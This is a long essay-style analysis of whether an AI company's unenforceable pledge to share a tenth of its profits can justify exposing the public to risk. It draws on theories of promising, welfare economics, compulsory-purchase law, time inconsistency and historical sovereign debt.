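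If nobody can stand in for humanity, the notice might still bind the company as an oath binds a doctor or a president. Thomas Aquinas understood an oath about future conduct as one that calls God to witness it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two recent accounts that involve no such party. Kyle Fruh treats oaths as a separate kind of voluntary obligation, owed to nobody, and Alida Liberman treats them as resolutions that allow no exceptions. Treating the notice as an oath would avoid the problems of who can hear it, accept it and release the company from it. But no member of the public could then say that the company owed them the money.

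Oaths also face an objection from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that nobody can be bound to himself alone, because "he that can bind, can release". Liberman would reply that people cannot revoke some of the vows they make. A company that wanted the public to take its notice as an oath would have to treat it as irrevocable.

### When the company can rewrite the pledge

Few companies treat their pledges that way. Companies publish charters and principles that their own boards can amend, and OpenAI has said it expects its operating principles to change. Someone who makes a promise normally can't get out of it unless the person they promised releases them. So if a company writes a pledge, reserves the power to change it alone and then changes it without asking anyone, that is evidence that it never made a promise.

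The evidence is not conclusive, because a legal power to change a document can exist alongside a moral duty not to use it. An aunt can legally rewrite her will, but if she has promised her nephew the house, she wrongs him by leaving it to somebody else. Whether the company has a similar duty depends on whether it reserved the right to change its mind when it made the pledge. If it told the public that the terms were fixed and later found a way to amend them, it has the same duty as the aunt. If it said from the start that the board might revise the terms, readers had no reason to think they were fixed. A power to correct errors or adjust for inflation is also much less damaging than a power to reduce the tenth to nothing.

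Molina thinks there is something between a promise and a mere plan, which he calls a commitment. His example is a couple, Paula and John, who agree to be sexually faithful. While the agreement lasts, Paula owes John her fidelity, and he may blame her if she cheats. But she can end the obligation at any time by telling him she no longer wishes to be bound. Molina compares a commitment to a lock with two keys, one for each of them, whereas only the promisee can release someone from a promise. Others would say that Paula remains bound until John releases her, and that her change of mind merely gives him an overwhelming reason to do so. Molina finds this implausible, since Paula sees herself as ending the arrangement rather than asking John to end it.

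If Molina is right, an amendable charter can create a directed duty. A company that secretly ignored its charter without amending it would wrong the people to whom it had committed itself, just as Paula would wrong John by having an affair. They would have no such complaint if the company openly deleted the clause. Molina's commitments also need uptake, so they create no duty to people who have never heard of the charter. And the company can end them most easily when the public would most want to hold it to its word, after the profits have arrived and the board has decided to keep them.

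### Can a company promise at all?

So far this report has treated the company as if it were a person who could make promises. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a similar view, arguing that a well-organised group can have judgements and aims of its own, which are not just a tally of its members' opinions.

Suppose the company's three directors must decide whether the tenth is due. They agree that it is due if the company has made a profit from AI and can afford to pay. Ann thinks both conditions are met. Ben thinks the company made a profit but cannot afford to pay. Carol thinks it could afford to pay but made no real profit. A majority therefore thinks each condition is met, but a majority also thinks the money is not due. To stay consistent, the board has to let some of its votes override others. If it votes on the two conditions and follows the result, the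 company will conclude that it must pay, although two directors disagree.

List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options and controls which it takes. A large AI company meets these conditions, so there is no obvious reason it could not promise. Raz also allowed that institutions can hold normative powers, though he thought the value of those powers needed a somewhat different explanation. Seana Shiffrin's theory is harder to extend to companies because it grounds the power to promise in people's need to form close relationships as equals, a need that corporations do not have.

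If the company itself made the promise, new directors cannot excuse themselves by saying they didn't make it. They now run the organisation that did, much as a new government takes on its predecessor's debts. Moving the business into a new legal entity with the same staff and managers should not cancel the promise either, at least morally, because then any company could release itself with paperwork. If the company closes for good, no promisor remains. Someone who thinks only individuals can promise would have to hold the original directors responsible, and they may have left long before there is any profit to share.

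Who is bound by a pledge also depends on who makes it. A chief executive who promises a share of his own wealth binds only himself, so his successor does not inherit the promise. A spokesperson who makes a promise without the authority to do so may not bind the company, but the company should correct the mistake once it knows that people believe the promise.

### What the company would still owe

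On the most natural reading of each account, the notice leaves the company with the following duties.

| Account | To whom the company owes the tenth |
|---|---|
| Scanlon | Readers who wanted the assurance and believed it |
| Thomson | Readers who accepted the invitation to rely on it |
| Reinach | Everyone the notice reached, unless they release the company |
| Gilbert | Only people who joined in the commitment |
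| Owens | Each person who could waive a share of their own; nobody, if the tenth is undivided |
| Raz | Possibly everyone, if the power to bind oneself to humanity is worth having |
| Rawls | Nobody in particular, but breaking the promise is unfair to those who keep theirs |
| Fruh, if the notice is an oath | Nobody, but the company must still pay |

On most of these accounts, the company owes a directed duty to some readers of the notice, but only Raz's and Owens's offer much hope of one to people who have never heard of it. For everyone else, the company has at best a duty owed to no one. Such a duty still has value because, as Salice and Massin point out, everybody has the same standing to demand that a company comply when it breaks a general moral requirement. A journalist in Oslo and a herder in Kenya could both condemn the company, but neither could insist on a share or bargain by offering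 to release it from its duty.

People who acted on the notice have a separate complaint, which does not depend on the company's having made a valid promise. Some may have taken a job there or given it money because they believed the world would share in the profits. Like the landlord's tenant, they are owed at least a warning if the plan changes. Thomson illustrates how much effort a warning can require with a man who tells a hurried traveller that it is ten o'clock, then sees from the town clock that it is 10:23. He must shout or run after her, even if this is inconvenient, but not if he has a sprained ankle and she is already a block away. A company can warn the public far more easily, by publishing another notice. In Thomson's view, someone who invites reliance must sometimes pay for the resulting losses as well.

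This duty may extend to people who never read the notice. If a doctor prescribes a drug because of its maker's false assurance that it is safe, a patient who falls ill has a complaint against the maker, even if she has never heard of it. Similarly, if legislators hold back from regulating because of the notice and the company then keeps the money, their constituents have a complaint against the company. Their complaint is about the harm that better regulation would have prevented, which may be much more or much less than their share of the tenth.

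## Can a promised benefit justify a risk before it is delivered?

People can complain that a company broke its word only after it has failed to pay, but anyone deciding whether the firm in the town may go ahead has to judge on the day work starts. Each resident already faces a 1% chance of losing $100,000 that day, and the $3,000 is still only a prospect. There are five main positions on what must be true that day for the benefit to justify the risk.

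| Position | What must be true when the firm starts work |
|---|---|
| Possible compensation | The firm's owners stand to gain so much that they could make up the residents' loss and still come out ahead. |
| Expected benefit | The $3,000, reduced for the chance that it never arrives, is worth more than the expected loss of $1,000. |
| Duty | The firm has a moral duty to pay the residents if the venture succeeds. |
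| Security | The residents, or a trustee acting for them, hold a secured entitlement to the money. |
| Payment in advance | The residents already have the money. |

Even when a pledge is unenforceable, compensation may be possible, the expected benefit may be good, and there may be a duty to pay. But such a pledge cannot provide security or payment in advance. It can therefore justify the risk only if one of the three weaker conditions is enough.

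### When the gainers could pay

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that help some people and hurt others. The standard example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which opened the country to cheaper foreign grain at the landlords' expense. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod had argued that the community gained more than the landlords lost only if everyone counted equally in some sense, and Lionel Robbins thought economists had no grounds to assume that. Kaldor answered that economists could avoid comparing people's welfare by asking only whether the gainers could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, turned this into a general standard of efficiency.

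Suppose the venture in the town is worth $5,000 per resident to the firm's owners. If we value the risk at its expected loss, each resident would need $1,000 in compensation. The owners could pay that and keep $4,000 per resident, so the venture passes the test. It would also pass if they paid nothing and had never pledged anything, so this justification doesn't depend on the pledge.

The best argument for the test is that almost every useful change hurts someone, so a society that waited until it had compensated every loser would give up a great deal of benefit. Hicks thought economists could agree about efficiency and treat compensation as a separate question, on which people's interests conflict. In 1941 he added that a community which kept adopting efficient changes would probably make nearly everyone better off in the end, because people who lose from one change gain from others. That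 is plausible when losses are small and fall at random, but it doesn't hold for a town that loses every time or a person killed by the first change.

The economist Amartya Sen calls compensation tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the gainers do pay, nobody has lost, and we can approve the outcome without a test. If they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should regard the change as an improvement. Sen imagines someone telling a loser that full compensation is possible, that nobody intends to pay it, and that this is merely a matter of distribution. According to *Pareto's compensation principle* (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou, 1999), Vilfredo Pareto took a similar view in 1894, holding that compensation should count in economic policy only if somebody carries it out.

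Hicks admitted that progress without compensation had left "a roll of victims". He also described a hard-boiled reply, that the losers should have allowed for such risks. He thought this reply was probably decisive for inventions and other ordinary changes that raise productivity. A weaver might have seen the power loom coming and learned another trade. The residents cannot prepare in this way for a loss that somebody else's venture forces on them, and nobody can prepare for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

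The test also has technical problems. Duke University's *Welfare Economics* (2023), a set of lecture slides, includes Tibor Scitovsky's discovery that a change can pass the test and, once a country has made it, reversing it can pass too. The legal scholar Gary Lawson, quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Department of “Duh”* (2010), points out that a change fails if even one person sincerely would not accept any sum for it, such as someone who values autonomy above any amount of money. A parent who would accept no payment for a chance that AI kills their children would have the same effect.

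### What US workers received

Trade policy shows that people harmed by a change can go uncompensated even when those who gain could afford to pay them. When President Kennedy sought to cut tariffs in 1962, Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. To qualify, workers had to trace their job losses to a particular tariff concession, and for most of the 1960s no group qualified. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, cut the benefits in 1981 and expanded the programme again in 2002 and 2009. The programme's authority lapsed in July 2022, and the Department of Labor stopped certifying new groups of workers.

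The hardest test was the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets that faced more of this competition with those that faced less. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, households lost about $549 a year in wages and salaries per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by about $58 a year per resident, roughly a tenth as much. Most of the increase came from general programmes such as medical, disability and retirement benefits, and Trade Adjustment Assistance contributed almost nothing.

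Economists who model the episode usually find a modest gain for the United States as a whole, so the winners probably could have compensated the losers. George DeMartino argues in *Harming Irreparably* that economists used the Kaldor-Hicks test to defend opening markets even though they knew this would harm many people, often the most vulnerable. Glick and Lozada, economists at the University of Utah, argue that their profession should identify the effects on each group and leave the verdict to public debate.

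The workers had more than a company's statement to rely on. A legislature had written their compensation into law and set up an office to hear claims, but narrow eligibility rules kept most of the money from reaching them. Since this happened even with a statute, people exposed to AI's risks can infer very little about what they will get merely from the fact that AI's winners will be rich enough to share.

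### When the benefit is likely enough

Someone who takes the second position wants the benefit to be probable as well as possible. Suppose the venture has an even chance of success. If the firm were certain to pay after succeeding, the promised $3,000 would be worth $1,500 to each resident at the start. If the firm were only two-thirds likely to pay, the promise would still be worth the necessary $1,000. How to estimate that likelihood is a separate problem.

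The argument that a promised benefit can justify a risk has two premises. The first is that people acting under uncertainty can base their decisions only on how likely the outcomes are and how much they matter. The second is that enforcement matters only because it makes delivery more likely. Ordinary practice gives the first premise some support. A health authority may start a vaccination campaign because of its expected benefits, though nobody vaccinated has an enforceable right to immunity. The second premise also has some support, because a promise from an honest and solvent firm can be worth more than a contract with a firm that is about to go bankrupt.

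Sen accepts that expected values often work well enough, but warns that the choice of probabilities needs justification. The firm making the promise knows the most about its own intentions, but also has the most to gain from a high estimate of the probability that it will keep its promise.

A deeper problem with the second premise is that payment, unlike a vaccine's effectiveness, is the firm's own choice. If the firm puts the chance of payment at two-thirds, it is treating that choice as something outside its control. It may be able to sign a trust deed today that would raise the chance to nearly 100%. If it can but doesn't, it is choosing to leave the residents uncertain about whether they will be paid.

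Suppose a surgeon could sterilise her instruments in ten minutes but doesn't bother. The operation may still be better for the patient, on average, than no operation. But that doesn't justify the extra risk of infection, because she could have offered the same operation without that risk. The firm likewise has to compare its plan with a venture whose payments are secured, not only with no venture.

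A defender of expected benefit can accept this and reply that it shows only that security is worth having when it is cheap. A likely benefit might still justify the risk where security is impossible or ruinously expensive. That reply is fair, and the argument then depends on whether AI companies really are unable to provide security. But it does not address Hansson's complaint that a favourable sum can hide an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.

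### When the firm has a duty to pay

A duty to pay changes the residents' position even if it doesn't make payment more likely. The firm can no longer treat the money as an optional gift. It would be wrong for the firm to keep the $3,000, and on some accounts of promising, doing so would wrong the residents in particular.

A case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg seems to show that a duty to compensate someone later can be enough to justify imposing a loss on them now. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone agrees that the hiker may do this and must pay the owner afterwards. Yet the owner had no contract, deposit or trustee to secure payment when the hiker broke in, and the hiker might turn out to be penniless.

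But the hiker will die without the cabin, has no way to ask the owner or arrange payment, and destroys only things that money can replace. If any of these were not true, the case would be weaker. If the hiker had spent three years planning the trip around the cabin, we would expect the hiker to call the owner first. A company that plans a venture years ahead has time to ask and to provide security, and some of the harms people fear from AI cannot be repaired.

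The duty position also has an odd result when the firm breaks its word. Suppose the directors make the pledge sincerely, but ten years later their successors keep the money. If the duty alone justified the risk, then imposing the risk was right and only the later refusal to pay was wrong. A resident who has lost $100,000 would find it strange to separate the two. To her, the firm put her in danger in return for money it then kept, and the directors who chose to do so also chose to rely on their successors to pay voluntarily.

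### How the law treats people who cannot refuse

Most legal systems let governments force owners to sell land for a public purpose, and many governments have given this power to railway companies. Because the owner cannot refuse, lawmakers and judges have had to decide how secure the payment must be before work begins. They could not rely on the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers. *Compulsory purchase*, a review of the economics, concludes that efficiency alone is an inadequate test because these cases also raise questions of equity.

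France has the strictest rule. Article 17 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man and the Citizen (1789) permits the state to take property only when the owner has been "previously and equitably indemnified". In *Decision no. 2012-226 QPC of 6 April 2012*, the Constitutional Council struck down a law that applied when someone had appealed against the compensation set by a court. The law let the authority take possession after paying the owner what it had offered and depositing the difference between that and the court's figure. The Council held that owners should in principle have full payment by the day they lose the property, and that a deposit is not the same as payment. But it left the law in force for more than a year because immediate repeal would have had "manifestly excessive consequences".

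The US Constitution requires just compensation for taken property but sets no time for payment. In *Cherokee Nation v. Southern Kansas Railway* (1890), the Supreme Court held that payment need not come first, provided the owner has "reasonable, certain, and adequate provision" for getting compensation before anyone disturbs the land. Congress had authorised a railway through Cherokee territory, and three referees valued the rights over about 148 miles of the line at $7,353. If the dispute over the valuation went to court, the company had to pay double that amount into court, not just offer to pay, before it could start work. It would gain title only once it had paid the final sum, and would become a trespasser if it failed to pay within a reasonable time.

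This arrangement meets the five-part test, but it was far from perfect. The Cherokee Nation put the value at $500 a mile, or about $74,000, so the deposit covered only a fifth of its claim. If the company went bankrupt, the Cherokee Nation might never receive the rest. The Court replied that nobody could reasonably demand absolute certainty. The security also dealt only with payment, not with the Cherokee Nation's claim that it should have been able to refuse. The Court overrode that refusal on the ground that the Cherokee were "wards of the nation".

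American courts often trusted a government to pay later for land it took, because the owner could collect from the public treasury with little risk. They were warier of private companies. In *Sanborn v. Belden* (1876), the California Supreme Court required a company that took land to place an adequate fund with a public agent. The court would not accept a bond, even one backed by solvent guarantors, and quoted the jurist Thomas Cooley, who objected to leaving a citizen to sue a corporation that "may or may not prove responsible".

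Article XIII, Section 5 of the Ohio Constitution, which dates from 1851, requires a company to pay or deposit compensation before it takes a right of way, "irrespective of any benefit from any improvement proposed". A railway could not pay a farmer less because the new line would make the rest of his farm more valuable. An AI company that offers general prosperity in return for present risk is making the same argument.

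A landowner whose land is taken is certain to lose something with a market price, while most people exposed to a risk may never be harmed. That is a reason not to require advance payment for every risk. The law usually requires drivers to carry insurance, for example, which secures payment for the people they injure without making them pay every pedestrian.

US judges still disagree about what security achieves. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the majority held that a government violates an owner's rights as soon as it takes property without paying. If the owner has a reliable way to claim the money later, courts will not normally stop the project, but the taking is still a violation. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with three colleagues, traced a different rule back to the late 1800s, under which a government could take property as long as it provided a reliable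 way to pay. Her rule corresponds to the security position. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but went further, treating payment as a condition of the power to take property at all, which corresponds to payment in advance.

Advance payment reaches people who would not live to receive a benefit in ten years. Heirs can inherit a secured claim to a later benefit, but a catastrophe on the scale that some AI researchers fear might leave no heirs. A firm that has not yet made a profit can hand out shares, which have a value on the day residents receive them and which residents can sell if they doubt the venture. Advance payment would still not settle every complaint, as Endörfer's example of the injured farmer with his 50 cents shows.

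### Nozick's price for crossing a boundary

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick set out three ways to treat an act that might violate someone's rights. A society could forbid it, permit it if the actor compensates the people it actually harms, or permit it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk. The firm's $3,000 looks like the third, because it goes to all the residents. However, they would get it only if the venture succeeded, and they might need it most if the venture failed.

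Nozick had already asked why people may not violate one another's rights whenever they are willing to pay compensation. One of his answers is that full compensation gives the victim no share of the gains. In the town, each resident would get $1,000, while the firm's owners would keep the remaining $4,000 of value. If the firm had to buy the residents' consent, they could hold out for more. An upfront payment of $3,000 would leave each side $2,000 better off, and nobody can say in advance that the residents would settle for less. A firm that skips the negotiation and sets its own price makes a decision that a voluntary exchange would have left partly to the residents.

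Another reason is that people can suffer from fear of a harm that never happens to them. If anyone were allowed to break your arm as long as they paid you afterwards, you would live in fear of it, and so would many people whose arms were never broken and who would therefore receive nothing. People who spend years worrying about an AI catastrophe that does not happen are in much the same position. A share of the profits might compensate them, but only if they receive it.

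Nozick's theory allows some risks to be imposed without consent, but it requires actual compensation. So an AI company that might not compensate people cannot use his argument just because it has promised to do so.

### If the benefit arrives after all

Suppose the firm goes ahead without providing any security, nobody is harmed, and ten years later every resident receives a cheque for $3,000. This outcome may not show that the firm was right when it went ahead.

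The best-known defence of this kind of thought is Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (1976). Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas without knowing whether he has the talent to become a great artist. Williams thinks that if anything can justify the choice, it is success. The choice therefore can't be justified until the painter has produced the work, and if he turns out to have no gift, he was wrong to go.

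Williams did not think that success would justify the painter's decision to everyone. The painter might succeed and have no regrets about it, yet still be unable to give his wife and children a justification they must accept. The firm in the town needs that kind of justification, because it must justify the risk to the people who bear it.

Later success also cannot give anyone permission beforehand. Two firms could have the same evidence, take the same precautions and make the same pledge, yet one venture could pay off while the other ruins its town. If success justified the first firm's decision, nobody could have known when the decisions were made which one was justified, so a regulator could not have allowed one and stopped the other. A firm might say instead that its decision will *probably* turn out to be justified, but that only restates the argument from expected benefit and faces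 the same objections.

The majority in *Knick* made a similar point about late payment by noting that a bank robber who returns the money has still robbed the bank. Returning the money matters a great deal to the bank, and likewise a firm that pays its $3,000 has done what it ought to do and leaves the residents with much less to complain about. But like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, the firm did something wrong when it exposed them to the risk on the day it started work, whatever happened afterwards.

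Another reason to be careful with the judgment of later generations is that only people who survive a risk can look back on it. If advanced AI brings great wealth, most people alive in 2060 may well be glad that companies pressed ahead. Anyone the technology killed along the way will have no say in that judgment, and if it had killed everyone, nobody would be left to judge.

### Would a demand for security block useful inventions?

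Many good things began as risky ventures with uncertain rewards. If inventors had been required to guarantee public benefits before starting, they might never have built railways or aircraft. Guaranteeing benefits in advance also has drawbacks for a company. Investors may refuse to fund it if it has signed away part of its future profits, and if it fixes the terms too early, it may commit itself to a poor use of the money.

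Most inventors do not need this kind of justification, though. They sell products to people who choose to buy them, impose risks that are small or shared by everyone, and pay for the damage they do. A demand for security applies only when someone imposes a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it and justifies it by promising them a future benefit.

Securing the promise need not be expensive either. A contract to hand over a tenth of any profits costs nothing if there are no profits. It will deter some investors, but only because it makes them believe the company will pay. If a company raises money more easily because investors doubt its pledge, it cannot reasonably expect the public to rely on that pledge. The risk of fixing the terms too early is a more serious concern, but a trust deed can address much of it by fixing the amount and letting trustees decide how to spend the money.

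The railways are some evidence that strict rules need not stop a new technology. From 1851, Ohio required railways to pay landowners or make a deposit, and by 1860 it had more miles of track than any other state. The comparison has limits, since a railway dealt with a known number of landowners, while an AI company that exposes eight billion people to risk would have to deal with them through a trustee.

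Nuclear power better supports the other side. To encourage the industry, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. In the 1970s the money would have come from reactor operators ($315 million), private insurers ($140 million) and the federal government ($105 million). For anything above the cap, Congress promised to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate". People living near two planned reactors in North and South Carolina sued. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) records that a federal trial court agreed with them that the cap allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally placed the cost on a few citizens. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the Act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina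 Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978).

So American law has let a dangerous industry go ahead with part of the compensation unsecured. But that part came on top of a large fund that victims could claim from, and it was promised by a legislature that had the power to tax and that the industry's neighbours could help vote out. An AI company's pledge to share its profits has none of these features unless the company adds them.

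Some people would object that there is no time for any of this, because a less careful rival will get there first. Article I, Section 19 of Ohio's constitution lets the state seize property before paying for it in wartime or another public emergency, though the state must still pay. If AI development were such an emergency, the urgency, not the pledge, would justify the risk. It would also be odd to let the company that profits from going ahead declare the emergency.

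### Justifying a risk and counting in its favour

The argument from a pledge ends with the claim that the pledge "helps to justify" the risk. This could mean that the pledge completes the justification, so the firm may go ahead, or only that it counts in the firm's favour and may or may not be enough together with everything else.

An unenforceable pledge can count in a firm's favour. Suppose a regulator has one licence to give and two equally dangerous applicants, and only one has sincerely promised the town a share of its profits. The regulator should take the promise into account, because it gives that firm a duty its rival lacks and may make payment more likely.

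It is harder to say whether a pledge can complete a justification when the upfront payment is too small. Suppose each resident needs $1,000 to cover their expected loss, and the firm pays each of them $800 in advance and pledges another $3,000. If the pledge has a 10% chance of being kept, someone who goes by expected benefit would value it at $300, bringing the total to $1,100, and would consider the venture justified. Someone who counts only guaranteed benefits would say that each resident is still $200 short.

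Whether a pledge can cover the last $200 depends on why the firm has not secured it. If the firm has done everything it reasonably can, and money can repair the harm, a credible pledge might fill a gap of that size, much as Congress's undertaking did for the reactors' neighbours. If the firm could have put the extra money in trust right away, the residents have no reason to accept its word instead. A firm that offers only its word is relying on the pledge to cover the whole $1,000.

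## How much should a benefit be discounted when nobody can enforce it?

We need to estimate the chance that the residents will get the firm's promised $3,000 before weighing it against their expected loss. The credibility discount is the amount we subtract from a promised benefit's expected value to account for the chance that the firm will not deliver it as promised.

### Four things that have to go right

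A resident receives a cheque only if the venture succeeds, the firm has the money, the terms of the pledge have not changed, and whoever runs the firm is willing to pay. The credibility discount covers only the last three conditions, because a firm whose venture fails has not broken its pledge.

Suppose the venture has a 60% chance of success. If the firm were certain to pay after succeeding, the pledge would be worth $1,800 to each resident. For the pledge to outweigh the expected loss of $1,000, the chance that the firm pays after succeeding must exceed 1,000/1,800, or about 56%. A 50% chance makes the pledge worth $900, which is too little, while a 95% chance makes it worth $1,710, a discount of only $90.

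Several fairly good chances can multiply to less than the 56% needed. Suppose a successful firm has a 90% chance of having the money, then an 80% chance of leaving the terms alone, then a 75% chance of still being willing to pay. The chance of delivery is 54%, and the pledge is worth $972. Each figure has to assume that the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions affect one another. For example, success makes the firm more likely to be able to pay, but it may also bring in new investors who would prefer that it didn't pay.

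Legal protections raise some of these figures more than others. If the firm cannot amend the terms alone, the 80% rises to nearly 100%. If a court can seize the firm's assets, the firm's willingness matters much less, but neither protection helps if the firm has no assets.

The firm might also pay only part of what it pledged. If there is a 50% chance that it pays in full and a 30% chance that it pays half, residents should expect 65% of the money, which makes the pledge worth $1,170. All these percentages are invented. Residents can base a starting estimate on the record of earlier pledges, but they should also consider what incentives the firm will have when the money is due.

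### Good plans that nobody will want to carry out

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan beforehand but the planner will have good reason to drop it later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a government that would prefer that nobody lived on a certain flood plain. The government announces that it will never build dams there, but if people build houses anyway, dams become the best policy. Builders can foresee this, so they put up the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents are another example. A promised monopoly encourages inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

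The firm's pledge has the same structure. Promising $3,000 helps the firm get the licence and the town's patience while it needs them. By the time the venture succeeds, the residents have already run the risk, so paying them gets the firm nothing more from that bargain.

The problem can arise even when policymakers are far-sighted and unselfish. The policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's account considers the whole future at every step, but nothing makes later policymakers take into account how their choices affected what people expected earlier. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. When the $3,000 falls due, the members of a charitable board may sincerely believe that the money would do more good buying vaccines for a poor country. An AI company that thinks its research will benefit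 everyone could always make a similar case for spending the public's share on more research.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can gain by limiting their own later choices. In one of his examples, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to stay silent, but once free would have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, which the kidnapper could expose if the victim talked. This is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise damaging or impossible to break. For the same reason, Schelling counted the "right" to be sued among a corporation's useful privileges, since few people would lend to a company that nobody could take to court.

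### When reputation is enough

A firm without a commitment device may still pay because it wants people to trust it in future. A simple model gives the most that this motive can support. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the pledge, *b* the value of the firm's good name in each later year, and δ (delta) the weight the firm gives to next year's money compared with this year's. By breaking the pledge, the firm saves *c* now but loses *b* in every later year. At today's values the loss is bδ + bδ² + bδ³ and so on, which adds up to bδ/(1 − δ). A firm that cares only about money therefore keeps its pledge if

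c ≤ b · δ/(1 − δ)

If the firm's reputation is worth $5 million a year and δ is 0.9, the limit is $45 million. The firm will keep a pledge that costs $20 million and break one that costs $100 million. Paying in instalments doesn't raise the limit, because a firm that stops paying also saves all the later instalments.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, found that a firm that relies on repeat customers keeps its word if its prices are far enough above its costs that it would lose more in future profits by cheating than it would gain. Customers enforce the bargain by refusing to buy again. But many of the people exposed to a risk buy nothing from the firm that imposes it, so they depend on its customers, staff and investors to punish it.

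Many businesses rely on agreements that nobody can enforce. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, describe informal agreements, within firms and between them, that last because both sides value the future relationship. But firms sometimes break these agreements, even when their employees can quit. The economist Halac cites First Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut discretionary bonuses, and IBM, which in the 1990s abandoned an implicit agreement not to lay people off.

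The condition has a worrying consequence for pledges to share profits, because a firm's reputation can secure a pledge when the public would get little but not when it would get a lot. Suppose the firm has pledged a tenth of its profits, and its reputation is worth enough to make it pay up to $45 million. It would pay the $20 million it owed on profits of $200 million, but keep the $100 million it owed on profits of $1 billion.

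However, the limit might rise as the firm grows, since a larger firm may have more customers to lose. If its good name were worth 2% of its total profits each year, the limit would be 18%, and the firm would pay the promised tenth however large its profits became. At 1%, the limit would be 9%, and the firm would never pay. Whether a company would keep an unenforceable pledge to share AI profits therefore depends on whether its need for trust grows as fast as its profits.

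How much a firm values future money matters just as much. A firm that is close to bankruptcy, or in a race it expects to win or lose within a year, might value next year's money at half of this year's. If its reputation were worth $5 million a year, the firm would then pay no more than $5 million to protect it.

### What made a king's promise credible

Rulers faced this problem long before companies did, because no court could make a king repay a loan. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for a year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8% in 1624, and did not repay the principal until 1628.

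North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, write that a ruler can make promises credible by building a record of keeping them or by accepting rules that don't allow him to break them. They add that rulers have very rarely succeeded through their record alone, largely because of war. A king who may lose his throne this year cares little about borrowing next year, so his discount factor δ falls just when he most wants the money.

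Medieval kings usually honoured their debts, but several stopped when they found a better source of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances. In the model, *b* had fallen because each king no longer needed the people whose wealth he took.

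After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament, which represented wealthy people, also set aside specific taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

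Historians dispute how much of this was due to 1688. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' objections that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution and that interest rates did not fall sharply afterward. North and Weingast's figures fit the second objection fairly well, since the government was still paying 14% five years after the revolution. But the 2012 article also credits constitutional reforms, though different ones.

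Interest rates also give a rough measure of the credibility discount. Before 1688, Holland could borrow at 4% while the English Crown paid between 6% and 30% on small, short loans. Suppose a lender could earn a safe 4% elsewhere and expected to lose everything if the king defaulted. A one-year loan at 30% would be worth making only if the king was at least 80% likely to repay it, since 1.04 divided by 1.30 is 0.8. Unlike the lender, people exposed to a risk without their consent can neither refuse it nor demand a higher return because the promise is unreliable.

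### When the public's leverage is passing

In the nineteenth century, wealthy elites in much of the West gave the vote to poorer people, who then taxed them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why the rich didn't simply keep power and promise the poor some money.

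In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The rich can offer them money in those years, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger has passed. If such years are rare, the promise is worth too little to prevent a revolution, so the rich extend the vote, which lets the poor set taxes even in quiet years. If the threat returns often, the rich will have to keep paying, so the poor can believe the promise without getting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson also discuss other explanations, such as a change in the elite's values and competition between parties for new voters. They think each played some part, but that fear of revolution was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote.

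In explaining its economics prize for Acemoglu, Robinson and a colleague, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) applies the same reasoning to economic reform. An autocrat's promise of reform is often not credible because he will have an incentive to break it. *The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory test of the general idea, in which more opportunities for commitment led to better outcomes for the group, even when using them required a shift in political power.

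AI companies currently depend on other people for building permits, electricity, customers and investment. A legislature could make some of these conditional on the companies sharing their profits. If AI later made one company responsible for much of the world's output, that company might need little from anyone. It might even be able to replace the employees who would have protested if it broke its pledge. Keeping the pledge would then cost the company an enormous amount, and it would have little reason to protect its reputation, so the public would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

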